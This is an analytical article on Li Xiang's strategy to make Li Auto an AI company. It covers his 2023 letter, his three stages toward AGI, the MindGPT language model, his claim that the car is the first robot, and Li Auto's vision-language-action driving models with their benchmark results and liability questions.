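# Li Xiang's goal of AGI and his plan to make Li Auto an AI company

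## Li Xiang, Li Auto and the announcement of 2023

Li Xiang, born in 1981, is a Chinese entrepreneur who founded the car website Autohome and then, in 2015, the carmaker Li Auto, where he is chairman and chief executive. Li Auto sells electric cars to families, and in its early years it sold mostly large cars with three rows of seats. On 28 January 2023, Li told staff that the company should become a global leader in artificial intelligence by 2030. Since late 2024 he has named a more ambitious long-term goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can.

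### The founder and the company

Li Auto was Li Xiang's third venture, and it nearly collapsed after a funding round failed at the end of 2018, according to 42HOW's *In Beijing, Ideals gave me a philosophy class*. It recovered with a single model, the Li ONE, and raised money on Nasdaq in 2020 and in Hong Kong in 2021. The Li ONE was an extended-range electric car, with electric motors to drive the wheels and a petrol engine to generate electricity on long trips. A family could drive on the battery in town and travel across the country without looking for a charger. In its 2021 strategy letter to employees, Li Auto described its typical buyers as parents with children, often with grandparents in the same household, and said that more than 70% of owners had their own parking space and charger.

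After the head of an international car brand said that Li Auto "has no technology", Li Xiang responded on stage at a customer event in August 2020 that his competitors cared nothing for users, according to 新浪网's *靠“奶爸”撑起千亿市值，他转身“豪赌”AI* (2026).

Li Auto delivered 133,246 cars in 2022 (Gabriella, *Li Auto*, 2023) and about 376,000 in 2023, when revenue reached 123.85 billion yuan. The company lost 2.27 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2022 and earned 265 million in the fourth (42HOW, *ideally come ashore*, 2023), leaving a loss of about 2 billion for the year. The announcement came after seven years of building the company and shortly before its first full-year profit, in 2023.

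### Some terms

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and used as the base for many products. Embodied intelligence is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a car or a robot. An end-to-end driving model learns from recordings of human drivers to turn sensor data directly into a driving path. Older systems used separate modules for perception, planning and control, and engineers wrote rules by hand for each situation.

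Engineers grade driving automation by level. At L2 the driver supervises throughout. At L3 the driver may stop supervising but must take over when the car asks, and at L4 the car needs no driver within set conditions, such as inside one city. Li Xiang uses L3 more loosely, for "supervised" self-driving in which the person in the car keeps watch and remains responsible. In 2023 Chinese carmakers were racing to release city NOA, short for navigation on advanced driver-assistance systems. The driver enters a destination, and the car steers, changes lanes and handles traffic lights. City NOA is L2 because the driver still has to watch the road.

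### The letter of 28 January 2023

Li Xiang sent the letter on the first working day after the Spring Festival. Most of it concerns sales records, values and rules of conduct. Only a few paragraphs discuss AI, under the heading "vision", which the company uses to mean what it wants to become in the medium and long term. The full English text in 42HOW's *Li Xiang releases a company-wide message* (2023) is a ChatGPT translation, and it calls the company "Ideal Car" because Li Auto's Chinese name, 理想, means "ideal". *理想汽车发布全员信 亏损压力下仍寻求技术发展路径* (李, 2023), an article on the news site Huanqiu, quotes the letter in Chinese, and these quotations support the translation of the central passages.

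Li Auto kept its mission, to create a mobile home and a happy home, but changed its vision. In 2021 it wanted to be "the world's number one smart electric vehicle enterprise" by 2030. It aimed for a fifth of the Chinese market for smart electric cars by 2025 and estimated that a leading company would need more than a quarter of the world market. The 2021 letter includes the line "Strategic goals must be measurable", but the new vision, to lead the world in AI by 2030, came without a measure. At a press briefing on 2 March 2023, whose transcript 理想汽车 (2023) published, Li Xiang gave only a rough one, saying that Li Auto must be in the top group, whether that group has three companies or five.

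Li Xiang explained the new ambition through two kinds of software. In Software 1.0, people design the logic and write the program, machines compute, and people use the result. In Software 2.0, machines learn from people through a loop of perception, decision, execution and feedback. Training takes place in the cloud, and machines then run the trained algorithm to serve people.

Li Xiang gave more technical detail in the March briefing than in the letter. Ordinary driver assistance, he said, draws boxes around whatever resembles a car or a person in flat images, gets the distance from radar, and follows rules for everything else, such as how hard to brake or what to do when someone cuts in. It cannot handle situations the engineers did not foresee. A Software 2.0 car builds a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings and records what the human driver saw, decided and did. The company trains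 a new model on those recordings, compares it with real drivers in the background, and installs it only if its quality has improved. He kept one layer of hand-written code, for traffic law.

Drawing on his own career, Li argued that only software that learns can change the physical world. Nearly everything had worked at Autohome except selling cars online. He attributed that failure to the 90% or more of the business that takes place offline, in storage, transport and delivery, which a website does not change. He saw the same limit in Uber and its Chinese counterpart Didi, whose apps find a car faster but don't make the trip cheaper.

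This is also why he called self-driving electric cars "the earliest artificial intelligence robots" in the letter. A car that sees the road, chooses and carries out a manoeuvre, and learns from the outcome runs the whole loop of Software 2.0. Li Auto was selling thousands of cars a month that could carry the sensors. The letter contains little argument for the claim beyond the definition.

He wrote that a "mother ecology" for AI in the physical world would grow from these first robots, and he listed its parts in pairs: AI algorithms and products that change people's lives, an AI operating system and inference chips, a training platform and training chips. Training chips are used in data centres to produce a model, which inference chips then run, in this case inside the car. The list was ambitious for a company that had delivered only about 257,000 cars. In March he gave practical reasons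 for the operating system, chips and training platform. A half-second delay that is tolerable on a phone can kill in a car, so the operating system has to respond within a guaranteed time. The United States had begun to restrict the sale of training chips to China. He estimated that general-purpose graphics chips used only about 20% of their capacity on large models, and that a purpose-built training system might cost a sixth as much as one made of Nvidia's A100 chips. He also put the cost of Li Auto's sensors and computer at $4,000 a car, against $1,500 for Tesla's.

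One commitment in the letter had a date. City NOA without high-definition maps, with end-to-end training, would begin to reach the road at the end of 2023. He named the ingredients as a Transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies ChatGPT, and "BEV perception", a bird's-eye view that software assembles from several cameras. (The English report in Pandaily's *Li Auto Aims to Become World’s Leading AI Enterprise in 2030* (2023) renders BEV as "battery electric vehicle", a fair warning about translations in this field.)

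The term AGI appears in neither the letter nor the long transcript of the March briefing. The earliest firmly dated use is in an interview from December 2024, which 新浪网's *李想不想造车了？* (2026) reprints in part. Li Xiang said there that he "often" described the road to AGI in three stages, so he had probably been using the term for some time, and an earlier example may well exist. In January 2023 he announced a plan to lead in AI for machines that move, and the goal of AGI came later.

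### Was he following ChatGPT?

OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months before the letter. In the December 2024 interview, Zhang Xiaojun, a technology writer at Tencent News, asked Li whether he was following the trend. He said no. He said the company had chosen AI as a key direction in September 2022 and had only made that strategy public in early 2023, because a public strategy attracts talent.

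In Wallstreetcn's English summary of the same interview, *Li Xiang talks about "Li Auto's" latest strategy* (2024), Li concedes that ChatGPT sped up the publication. That remark should carry limited weight because it is missing from the Chinese extract, where he gives recruitment as the only reason. The two reasons are compatible, since the word "AI" attracted talent more easily in January 2023 than it had in September.

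The September 2022 date rests mainly on Li Xiang's word. *理想的AI改造，和离开它的人* (李 and 龚, 2026), an investigation for the business outlet LatePost that included nearly 20 interviews with current and former staff, also gives that date but cites no document or witness for it. Li Xiang had earlier given a different account. In the January letter he traced the AI ambition to the company's founding, and at the March briefing he said the plan to become a leading AI company by 2030 dated from 2015.

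That older version is hard to reconcile with the 2021 strategy letter, which never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence" in its English translation and sets winning at cars as the goal for 2030. Much of the letter still points towards AI. Li Auto expected L4 to be standard on every smart electric car by 2030, described self-driving as the car's future operating system, and predicted that "data and chips" would decide the final contest. The letter also uses a loop of perception, decision, execution and feedback as a model for running a company. *Li Xiang's thinking and strategic transformation* (ViewMaster, 2023) reports that Li Xiang called smart electric cars "the core entry point for the AI era" in a 2021 speech to his team. AI was then a means of winning at cars. By January 2023 this order had reversed, which would be consistent with a decision in September 2022.

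The March briefing is better evidence for his side than anything he said about dates. In it, he described ChatGPT and self-driving as two different branches of AI. Chatbots, he said, learn to think, and people don't mind much when they confidently talk nonsense, while driving systems learn to act, and their mistakes injure people. He was following Tesla, and admitted that Li Auto began serious in-house work on self-driving only after Tesla had shown that the approach worked. The January letter also discusses cars, chips and robots but no language model, which he would surely have mentioned if he had been copying ChatGPT.

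The record is less clear for language models. uSMART's *理想汽車(02015.HK):ChatGPT面世前已啟動大語言模型訓練* reports that Chen Wei, a Li Auto manager, said the company began training them before ChatGPT came out. Yet the project for MindGPT, the company's own language model, started in the first quarter of 2023, according to 新浪網's *理想为啥说自己是一家AI公司？* (2026). Both can be true if the earlier work was small or had another purpose. The charge that Li Auto followed ChatGPT therefore looks weak for its driving programme, which followed Tesla, but stronger for its language model and the timing of the announcement.

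### Doubts at the time

English-language trade reports mostly just relayed the letter's news. Writing for Huanqiu on the day the letter came out, 李 compared it with the company's accounts. Research spending had grown from 1.1 billion yuan in 2020 to 4.71 billion in the first three quarters of 2022, rising from 11.6% to 17% of revenue. The company had lost money every year since its listing, and the third quarter of 2022 was its worst yet, with a loss of 1.65 billion yuan and a gross margin of 12.7%, more than ten percentage points lower than a year before. 李 warned that more research could make it even harder to turn a profit.

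The second doubt was about skill. 李 cited a July 2022 ranking by the research firm LeadLeo that put XPeng first in driver assistance among China's new carmakers and NIO second, slightly ahead of Li Auto and Neta. On the day of the letter, XPeng's chief executive promised automated driving in more than 50 Chinese cities.

The worry about money turned out to be mistaken. Li Auto had returned to profit in the quarter that had just ended, though the results were not yet out, and it made a profit for 2023 as a whole. The worry about skill was better founded. Li Auto had begun its own driver-assistance work only in 2021, when NIO and XPeng both already had systems on the road. Li Xiang says it started late because it had been the worst of its peers at raising money and had to finish a car first. 李 and 龚 add that it took up city NOA in 2023, later than XPeng and Huawei and with far fewer people.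 Huawei reportedly had over 2,000 staff just to write driving rules, more than three times Li Auto's entire driving team.

The company nevertheless made a bigger promise at the Shanghai motor show in April 2023: city NOA in 100 cities within the year, according to 新浪网's *端到端上车!理想智驾有啥变化* (2026). It released the end-to-end system to its more than 320,000 eligible users on 23 October 2024, about ten months after the date in the letter.

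Li Xiang returned to the subject on these later occasions, for which 李 and 龚 supply the dates unless the line names another source:

- 25–27 December 2024: the first "AI Talk" series, which 车市进言's *理想汽车:成为全球领先AI企业 要做人工智能的汽车化* (2026) dates.
- 27 March 2025: speech at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, covered by 陈 and 吕 (2025), in *理想汽车董事长李想:汽车产业将迎来通用人工智能时代*.
- Spring 2025: conversation with reporters at the Shanghai motor show, and two weeks later the second "AI Talk".
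- November 2025: earnings call for the third quarter, covered by 雷 (2025), in *李想要all in*.
- 26 January 2026: strategy meeting for nearly all staff.
- May 2026: video podcast with the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao.

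## Li Xiang's case for AGI as a carmaker's goal

Li Xiang made his fullest case for AGI in an interview with Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News, which Li Auto released on 25 December 2024. He had hardly appeared in public for the previous nine months, and he had no new car to present. Zhang first asked why he no longer wanted to build cars. Li answered that he still did, but that electric drive was only the first half of the contest between carmakers. He said the second half would be about intelligence, by which he meant real AI, not conventional software.

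### One tree and a forest

Zhang asked Li Xiang why he insisted on the term "AI company" when "electric-car company with AI technology" would have fitted just as well. He answered that what he called the greatest regret of his life was picking a very narrow field of the mobile internet at Autohome. The company did well there, but he may have missed a forest for the sake of one tree. For his third company he wanted a forest, and to be the biggest thing in it. According to Wallstreetcn's *Li Xiang publicly speaks out after 9 months* (2024), he also wanted to go from heading a car company to heading an AI company.

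His slogan for this, as Zhejiang Daily printed it in Chinese, was that Li Auto does not make cars intelligent but puts AI into cars. The car becomes one of several places where the company's AI runs. To show that this was not a sudden change, he pointed out that the logo had never included the word "auto" and that the operating company was still called Beijing Car and Home Information Technology, in Alibaba's English translation of the interview. This evidence is thin, because the operating company's name contains the word "car" and the Chinese brand name, 理想汽车, ends with the Chinese word for "car".

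Li makes a better comparison with Apple, which he said could go on to other things because it was never only a company that sold Macs. He also recalled telling early investors that he would understand large software better than carmakers and manufacturing better than software companies.

Li Xiang's regret over Autohome explains why he wants a large field, but not why a carmaker should succeed in AGI. Calling Li Auto an AI company doesn't explain much either, because he also thinks every company should be an AI company in the AI era, according to 新浪网's *理想为啥说自己是一家AI公司？*. In his view, having its own foundation model would set Li Auto apart.

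### The foundation model as operating system

Li Xiang argued that China has hundreds of electric-car companies because its supply chain is so complete. Operating systems and large cloud services are harder to make, and few companies can do it. He expects foundation models to divide the car industry in the same way, with only a few companies able to make them. In the Chinese transcript that 新浪网 reprints, he calls the foundation model the "operating system plus programming language" of the AI era. He expects a "super product" built on it that can use every device and service by itself. People would reach those devices and services through the AI, so the company that owns the model would control access to them.

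Li Auto already had more than a million owners, or three to five million people including their families. For many of the children, the company's voice assistant, Lixiang Tongxue, was the first AI product they had used. They used it to draw pictures and talk over their homework. Li Auto released it as a phone app on 27 December 2024, and Li Xiang wanted it on computers and perhaps glasses too. On phones, though, it competes with Doubao, Kimi and Baidu's Ernie Bot, which people can use without buying a car.

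The strongest part of Li's argument is that a carmaker has a driving model to develop alongside its language model, which a chatbot company lacks. Li Auto was building both, and he expected them to become one. A language model has to understand three-dimensional space, which flat pictures do not fully capture, while a driving model has to handle situations that it has not memorised. Xie Yan, Li Auto's chief technology officer, later gave an example of such a situation, reported in *32问理想AI转型* (国仁 and 颐圣, 2026). A car can bump an ostrich and drive on, but bumping an elephant may overturn the car. A model trained only on sight and action, with no examples of either animal, cannot predict this difference. Xie thinks the ability to reason about such cases comes from language.

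If that is right, a company that works on both kinds of model has an advantage. But merging the two was still only a forecast. The 新浪网 analysis of the 2024 talks found no workable technical route to it, although Li Auto had begun early training. In the June 2026 interview with 国仁 and 颐圣, Zhan Kun, who leads the company's foundation models, still preferred a vision-based model for driving and a language-based one for conversation. He described a single model native to both as a possible long-term trend.

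### Why not use someone else's model?

Most Chinese carmakers use an outside supplier's language model for their voice assistants, though NIO, XPeng and Geely, like Li Auto, develop their own. The case for using another company's model became stronger once DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made capable language models openly available.

*Long road to go until AI passes its driving test* (Li Fusheng, 2025), a China Daily article, covers a May 2025 interview in which Li Xiang accepted that an open model was a good starting point. "If DeepSeek is like Linux," he said, Li Auto wanted to build the Android of smart driving. Linux is a free core for operating systems, and Google built Android on it by adding what a phone needs. Similarly, Li Auto would take the language part from the open models and build the vision and action parts itself from driving data. He argued that no one else would collect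 three-dimensional driving data for Li Auto or fit the model to the limits of the chip in its cars. He also promised to open-source Li OS, the car operating system the company had spent four years developing, partly in return for what it had gained from DeepSeek.

This is a good answer for driving, but it gives up some of what Li claimed in December. He then described the foundation model as something that few companies could make and that Li Auto had to master. By May he treated the language part as something Li Auto could get for free. Google did not need to write one of the world's three best kernels for Android to succeed, and Li Auto could likewise build a good driving model without one of China's three best language models. The answer is weaker for the phone assistant, where driving data and car chips hardly matter.

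### Three stages of AGI

Zhang asked Li Xiang, who is known for product design, how AI products would change as the technology improved. Li described three stages on the way to AGI.

He calls the first "enhancing my abilities". The AI helps, but the person makes the final decision and is responsible for it. His example is L3 driving, a term he uses loosely to mean that the car drives while he watches and steps in if something goes wrong. AI of this kind makes life easier and more efficient, but it isn't yet good enough to take over the responsibility.

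In the second stage, "becoming my assistant", a person hands over a task or a series of tasks, and the AI completes them alone and takes responsibility for the result. A parent could tell an L4 car to fetch a child from school, and the car would drive there with no adult on board, recognise the child's face and open the door. Li Xiang compares this stage to the iPhone 4 because he expects mass adoption to begin here. He said no carmaker had reached it.

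The last stage is the "silicon-based family member". It belongs to the family and may even be its chief organiser, and it knows Li Xiang, his children and his friends, perhaps better than he does. It sees what needs doing and manages the home on its own judgement, without being given instructions or tasks. It also keeps his memories, which would become part of it and live on after his body is gone. The idea comes from Li Auto's mission to create a mobile home and a happy home. He said that L4 completes the mobile home and that the silicon-based family member is the happy home. He was most excited by his belief that he and his team could get there within their lifetimes.

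Li Xiang's stages work well as an answer to a question about products, because a buyer can tell at once what each would change at home. But AGI normally refers to breadth of ability, whereas Li Xiang ranks AI by who is responsible for the result and by its role in a family. A narrow system can therefore easily rank above a broad one. An L4 car that could do only the school run would belong to his second stage, while a model that could draft contracts, write software and diagnose illnesses would stay in the first for as long as someone had to check its work.

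Only the last stage seems to require broad abilities, because running a household involves many different jobs. Even at that stage, preserving memories is separate from general intelligence, since a fairly limited system could store a great deal about a person. Li Xiang did not explain how his memories would get into the AI or what it would mean for them to continue there.

Li uses L3 loosely, which blurs the line between his first two stages. The supervised driving he describes is L2, and a true L3 car already does, for part of the journey, what he reserves for the second stage. He later moved closer to normal usage. Gasgoo's *From Building Cars to 'Building Humans'* (May 2026) reports a timetable in which L3 means "conditional autonomy" and runs from 2023 to 2028, with L4 to follow by 2033.

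Guolian's *How do you view the layout of Ideal Car in AI?*, a broker's note from January 2025, matches the three stages to L3, L4 and L5 driving. The match fails at the last stage, because L5 requires a car to drive itself anywhere but not to know anything about anyone's children. The note also uses "agent" for the last stage, while Li Xiang used it for the second.

The whole plan depends on responsibility, which Li Xiang left vague. An AI cannot pay damages, so if the car on the school run hits a cyclist, the manufacturer, an insurer or the parent who sent it will have to, and he did not say which. The silicon-based family member raises a harder problem, because without instructions it has to work out what a family wants, including when its members want different things. Li Xiang described this as help around the house and did not discuss how the family would overrule the AI.

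The 2026 timetable comes closer to measuring ability by comparing humanoid robots with people of different ages. The robots would be comparable to a six-year-old by 2035, a twelve-year-old by 2040, and an eighteen-year-old some time later, around when AGI arrives. Li Xiang will turn 59 in 2040, so the dates are at least consistent with his hope of seeing AGI.

### Tools that do not yet save time

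By May 2025, Li Fusheng reports, Li Xiang was sorting AI in another way, into three groups: tools that supply information, like a search engine; tools that assist people; and tools that produce, meaning agents that do the work in a person's place. He put most AI applications of the time in the first group. "AI is improving fast, but my working hours haven't shortened," he said, and he took this as a sign that AI was not yet doing people's jobs for them. This is weak evidence, because a chief executive who saves an hour will probably fill it with more work. But it led him to a useful test, whether an agent can replace a person in a demanding professional task. He meant to judge driving systems and in-car assistants by this test.

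The two schemes overlap, although he uses the word "assistant" differently in each. In December, an assistant did the whole job alone and was responsible for the result. By May, the word meant a tool that still left the job to its user, and he called a tool that did the whole job a production tool. Information tools and assisting tools therefore both fit inside his first stage, and production tools correspond roughly to the second. Nothing in the May scheme matches the silicon-based family member. He had moved from asking who is responsible to asking whether AI saves labour. Labour saving is easier to check and closer to the usual idea of AGI, but the products Li Auto was then selling look less impressive by that measure.

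### What he committed

When Zhang suggested that "AI company" was just a bigger story, Li Xiang replied that Li Auto was spending more than 10 billion yuan a year on research and development, nearly half of it on AI. He said the company's language model had to rank among the top three in China within a few years, measured against the leading technology companies as well as other carmakers, and that he would pay for whatever computing power that took. When asked whether he would give up the assistant or self-driving if money ran short, he said he would cut something else.

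The deadline varies between versions. In the Chinese transcript, he gives it as "the next few years". Near the end of the interview, in Alibaba's translation, he gives 2025 as the deadline for both a top-three place in language and first place in China in "spatial intelligence", his term for the AI behind self-driving. Wallstreetcn lists both as short-term goals. The 新浪网 analysis applies the 2025 deadline only to driving, so the 2025 date for language may be a translation error.

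At the Zhongguancun Forum in March 2025, Li Xiang discussed the cost of AGI and said that it had no mature business model yet. This could favour a carmaker, because car sales can pay for research that earns nothing, as long as those sales hold up. Two months later he said that Li Auto had tripled its planned budget for training infrastructure that year. Li Fusheng's report does not give the original figure, so it is unclear how much money was added.

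Li Auto put 11.3 billion yuan into research and development in 2025, about half of it into AI, and 33 billion over three years, according to Gasgoo's *AI and Embodied Intelligence Are Not a Diversion for Li Auto*. Its AI spending in 2025 was therefore between five and six billion yuan. China's six best-known language-model start-ups raised at least 20 billion yuan in 2024, an average of a little over three billion each. Li Auto's AI budget is larger than that average, but on Li Xiang's own list it also has to cover self-driving and AI for business and industry. Li Auto's annual report for 2025 links the increase in AI investment to "embodied AI offerings", which suggests that language was not the main priority.

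### Where MindGPT stands

Li Auto unveiled its language model, MindGPT, in June 2023 and put it into its cars at the end of that year. It was the first carmaker's model to complete the registration China requires for public generative AI services. By December 2024, the company had trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, including driving and conversation data. The 新浪网 analysis placed MindGPT near the front of the car industry for training data and investment, but outside the first tier of language models.

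Independent rankings offer little support for a top-three claim. MindGPT was not among the more than 40 models listed by the benchmarking platform SuperCLUE when Li Xiang set the target, according to Sensi Tech Hub's *China's Tesla rival Li Auto wants to expand into an AI*, a copy of a South China Morning Post report. The top four models came from Zhipu, SenseTime, Oppo and Alibaba. Oppo makes phones, which suggests that a manufacturer from outside the AI industry could rank near the top. A press test of the new phone app, 新浪网's *理想首个AI应用实测*, rated its image recognition close to GPT's but its writing poor.

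*Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ranked models on reasoning that combines text and images. ByteDance's Doubao scored highest among the Chinese models with 85 points, followed by Alibaba's Qwen with 81, and Kimi, SenseChat and Step with 80 each. MindGPT was not in the top 13. The researchers may not have tested it, so its absence is weaker evidence than a low score would be. Still, a company with a top-three model would have good reason to get it ranked.

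Gasgoo's *Li Xiang Talks AI, A Chasm Behind Him?* reports that by June 2026 the in-house large model Li Auto showed on stage had a different name, Mach Mind. In January 2026, according to Gasgoo's *The All-New Li Auto L9 Is Not Just a Good Car*, Li Xiang told staff that no more than three companies in the world would succeed in combining foundation models, chips, operating systems and embodied intelligence, and that Li Auto meant to be one of them. That is a larger ambition than building a top-three language model in China, but it requires all four parts, and the language model no longer has to beat Alibaba's or ByteDance's.

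## Li Xiang's case that the car is the first robot

In his 2023 letter, Li Xiang called self-driving cars the earliest AI robots but gave little argument for it. He explained his reasoning in December 2024, when Zhang Xiaojun asked whether Li Auto would build humanoid robots.

### The simplest robot

Li Xiang's definition of embodied intelligence, which Gasgoo quotes, covers any machine that has sensors, models and processors and can work on its own, so a self-driving car qualifies. In the Chinese transcript that 新浪网 reprints, he calls the future car a 空间机器人, or "spatial robot", which some English versions translate as "space robot".

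He then compared the car, a "non-contact" robot that has to avoid touching things, with household robots, which have to grip and lift things without breaking them. He added that roads are standardised, with the same signs everywhere, and that road users have learnt the traffic rules. He concluded that the car is "already the simplest robot" (translated from 新浪汽车's *李想:未来百分百会做人形机器人，但先要解决L4自动驾驶*, 2026). If the industry cannot make a car drive itself, he said, other AI robots will remain very limited.

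Driving is a narrower task than housework, and roads are more structured than kitchens, but the difficulty of a task also depends on how often the machine may fail. A robot that drops one sock in fifty is still useful, while a car that misjudges one junction in fifty will soon kill someone. A company could fail to reach the extreme reliability that L4 demands and still build a home robot that does many jobs with modest reliability, so L4 is not the prerequisite that Li Xiang makes it. Roads also have untrained users, such as toddlers and dogs.

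Li Xiang himself mentions simpler robots than the car, such as the automated carts that already move goods around factories. He was more careful in a post of 11 June 2026, reported by the news site 凤凰网, where he wrote that embodied AI in the form of a car "may" be the first AI robot to enter the physical world.

His own account of Software 2.0 contains a better reason to start with cars. More than a million owners demonstrate driving to their cars every day, and no humanoid robot has that many owners demonstrating its job. There is also a commercial reason. On the November 2025 earnings call, according to 新浪网, he predicted that the most valuable embodied AI product of the next ten years would be a car that acts automatically and on its own initiative.

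### No robotaxis, and humanoids "not now"

Li Xiang put the chance that Li Auto would build humanoid robots at "100%, but not now". Its rival XPeng had shown one seven weeks earlier, which is pictured in CnEVPost's *Li Auto Will Eventually Venture Into Humanoid Robots, Says CEO*. He wanted to solve L4 autonomous driving first, because he thought a company that could not master the car, the simplest robot, should not try a harder one.

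When asked whether he would follow Elon Musk into robotaxis, Li said he didn't want to, and cited the company's mission of a mobile and happy home. He argued that people buy a car for the same reason they buy a house, which is to have a stable, safe and comfortable place for their family. He expected L4 to make family cars cheaper, so that more people would own one. In Alibaba's translation, he said the next five or ten years would show whether robotaxis or privately owned self-driving cars became the norm.

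The argument about cost applies at least as well to robotaxis. L4 removes the driver's wage from the price of a taxi ride, and a taxi can spread the cost of its sensors over many passengers a day, while a family car is parked most of the time. Li Xiang's position makes more sense as a choice to sell to families with children, who have more reason than most to keep their own car because they travel with luggage and child seats.

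Li Auto held to "not now" for little more than a year. In February 2026, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the company was formally entering humanoid robotics, had put car and robot development under one hardware organisation and was recruiting across the field. Li Auto had not solved L4, but Li Xiang's view of the competition had changed. He had told staff in January that 2026 was the last chance for any company to become a leader in AI. By May, Gasgoo reports, Li Auto had started work on a wheeled robot for factories and shops, and on a humanoid for which it would concentrate on precise control and durability.

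### How a VLA model drives

The technical link between cars and robots is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single model that takes in images and language and outputs physical actions. Engineers first built such models for robot arms. In a car, the action is a path for the next few seconds, which the steering and brakes follow.

Li Auto's earlier system combined a fast end-to-end model that planned the path with a slower vision-language model that interpreted difficult scenes. Both ran in the car on a pair of Nvidia computers, and Li Auto had delivered them in more than 400,000 cars by March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *VLA* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Li Auto's head of self-driving research. The VLA model merged the two, ran on one computer and determined when a scene needed slow thinking. The abstract describes it as an early form of an agent for the physical world.

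In the second "AI Talk", in May 2025, Li Xiang compared the generations of driving software to kinds of animal. Rule-based software with detailed maps had the intelligence of an insect, which responds in fixed ways. End-to-end software was like a mammal that can copy what people do without understanding the world. A VLA model would have human intelligence, because it could also reason about what it saw. The comparison describes the designs fairly well, but human intelligence was still an aspiration, and the product needed a person to supervise it.

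He described the training as three steps, each with a counterpart in how people learn to drive:

- **Pre-training** supplies common sense about the world and traffic. The company trains a large vision-language model on images, three-dimensional data and text, then trains a smaller model to imitate it so that it fits in the car.
- **Post-training** is driving school. Engineers add recordings of what drivers did, and the model learns to produce actions.
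- **Reinforcement learning** is practice on the road. The model tries manoeuvres and gets rewards for good ones, based partly on human feedback and partly on results in simulation.

The simulation comes from a "world model" that reconstructs real streets and generates new situations in them, according to 理想汽車's *2025 中期報告* (2025), the company's interim report. The VLA model can crash there without hurting anyone. Li Auto first delivered new cars with the VLA model on 20 August 2025, when deliveries of the i8, a six-seat electric SUV, began.

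### MindVLA-o1 and MindVLA-U1

Li Auto presented a successor, MindVLA-o1, at an Nvidia conference in March 2026. In a post that Huanqiu reprinted, Li Xiang compared existing end-to-end systems to a person who has watched 100,000 hours of dashcam video and then goes straight out to drive. He also criticised the bird's-eye view, which he had chosen as one component in 2023, because it loses height. The new model has a vision encoder that works in three dimensions from the start and identifies objects as it locates them. He said the model could perceive and reason about space more than 500 metres away and simulate the next few seconds before acting.

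At the end of the post, he claimed the company had verified that the same VLA model could drive a car and control a robot. Huanqiu's report does not say which robot, what it did or how often it succeeded.

*MindVLA-U1* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a related driving VLA from Li Auto, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University. Seven of the nine authors list Li Auto as an affiliation, so this is largely the company's own research. They built the main version on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model from Alibaba, which fits Li Xiang's plan to take language ability from open models and add the driving himself.

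Earlier driving VLAs often wrote the path out as text-like tokens, which are too coarse for steering, or used a separate module to produce it. MindVLA-U1 produces language and a continuous path from one network. Training mixes a real path x₀ with random noise ε to get xₜ = tε + (1 − t)x₀, where t is the share of noise, and the model learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the path to the noise. To plan, the model starts from pure noise and moves opposite to the predicted direction, reaching a five-second path in two steps. The language part can also select an intent, such as "left" or "straight", to guide the path. A compact memory carries information from one video frame to the next.

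The researchers tested the model on a Waymo collection of 4,021 driving clips, each about 20 seconds long, chosen for rare situations. Human raters had scored three possible paths for each scene on a scale of 0 to 10. The model's planned path gets the score of the nearest rated path if the two are close enough, and loses points as it moves farther away.

| Version | Validation clips | Test clips |
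|---|---|---|
| MindVLA-U1 | 7.83 | 7.77 |
| With language-chosen intent | 7.92 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 8.20 | 7.87 |
| Path the human driver took | 8.13 | – |

The best version beat the human drivers on the validation clips by 0.07 points, and its 7.87 was the highest score reported on the official test. But the reinforcement learning used the same metric as its only reward, and the model planned paths for recorded scenes without driving them. The test has a larger share of scenes that call for urgent stopping or giving way, which are also scenes where safety matters most. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower test score to this larger share, because "left", "right" and "straight" are poor guides in such scenes.

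The results give little support to Li Xiang's idea that language brings driving closer to human intelligence. Choosing an intent through language raised the score by 0.09, while reinforcement learning raised it by 0.37. When the model answered a question about the scene before planning, it took 2.6 seconds on a data-centre chip, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 72 metres. Skipping the language step cut this to a tenth of a second and lowered the score by only 0.09. Language may still have helped indirectly, since all versions started from a model trained on it, but reasoning in words made little difference even on clips chosen because they were unusual.

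### Safety and responsibility

A model that learns from human drivers can pick up their bad habits. Li Xiang's remedy is "superalignment", his name for training that makes the driving model follow traffic rules and human driving norms. Elsewhere in AI, the word refers to the much larger problem of controlling systems more capable than people. In 2023 he had planned to keep one layer of hand-written code for traffic law. Training gives a weaker guarantee than such code because learned habits can fail in situations the training didn't cover.

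The limits of driver assistance were a public issue by then. A crash in late March 2025 killed three people in a Xiaomi car. Xiaomi said its driver-assistance system had been steering until the driver took over, seconds before the car hit a barrier. Li Fusheng reports that in April, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating in their marketing and to make drivers fully aware of what the systems could and could not do. When an interviewer asked in May whether smart driving had reached a plateau, Li Xiang answered, "This is the darkest hour before the dawn."

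At a launch event on 15 June 2026, he said that a conventional smart car abruptly hands control back to the driver in extreme weather or an unfamiliar scene, which is legal but the least safe thing it could do, according to 新浪网. He added that nearly half of accidents happen at the moment of takeover. The report gives no source for the figure and doesn't say which accidents it covers, but the Xiaomi crash fits the pattern he described.

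At the same event he defined an embodied AI car as an electric car, a professional driver, an AI computer and a life assistant in one. It has to protect people and be safer than a human driver, complete tasks independently, and work more efficiently than a person. 孙 (2026), in *是‘四位一体’的结合体！”李想再谈“具身智能汽车”，理想汽车美股股价盘前上涨超2%*, describes a demonstration in which a car, after one spoken instruction, moved to a charging bay, charged itself and returned to an ordinary parking space.

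Li Xiang contrasted protection with "functional safety", which he said put the maker's exemption from liability first, according to 新浪网. That is unfair to the engineers who work on functional safety, which normally means preventing harm when a car's electronics malfunction. An AI car needs it as much as any other. His point about the handover was stronger, but his standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because a car that never hands a dangerous situation back to the driver is an L4 car.

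He held the person responsible for errors at L3 and the AI at L4, but left open who pays for them. In 2026 he criticised other companies for avoiding liability, though the reports of his speech mention no promise that Li Auto would accept it. The phrase "professional driver" is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's demand for modest marketing. Li Auto had called the VLA system "driver assistance" in its interim report ten months earlier.

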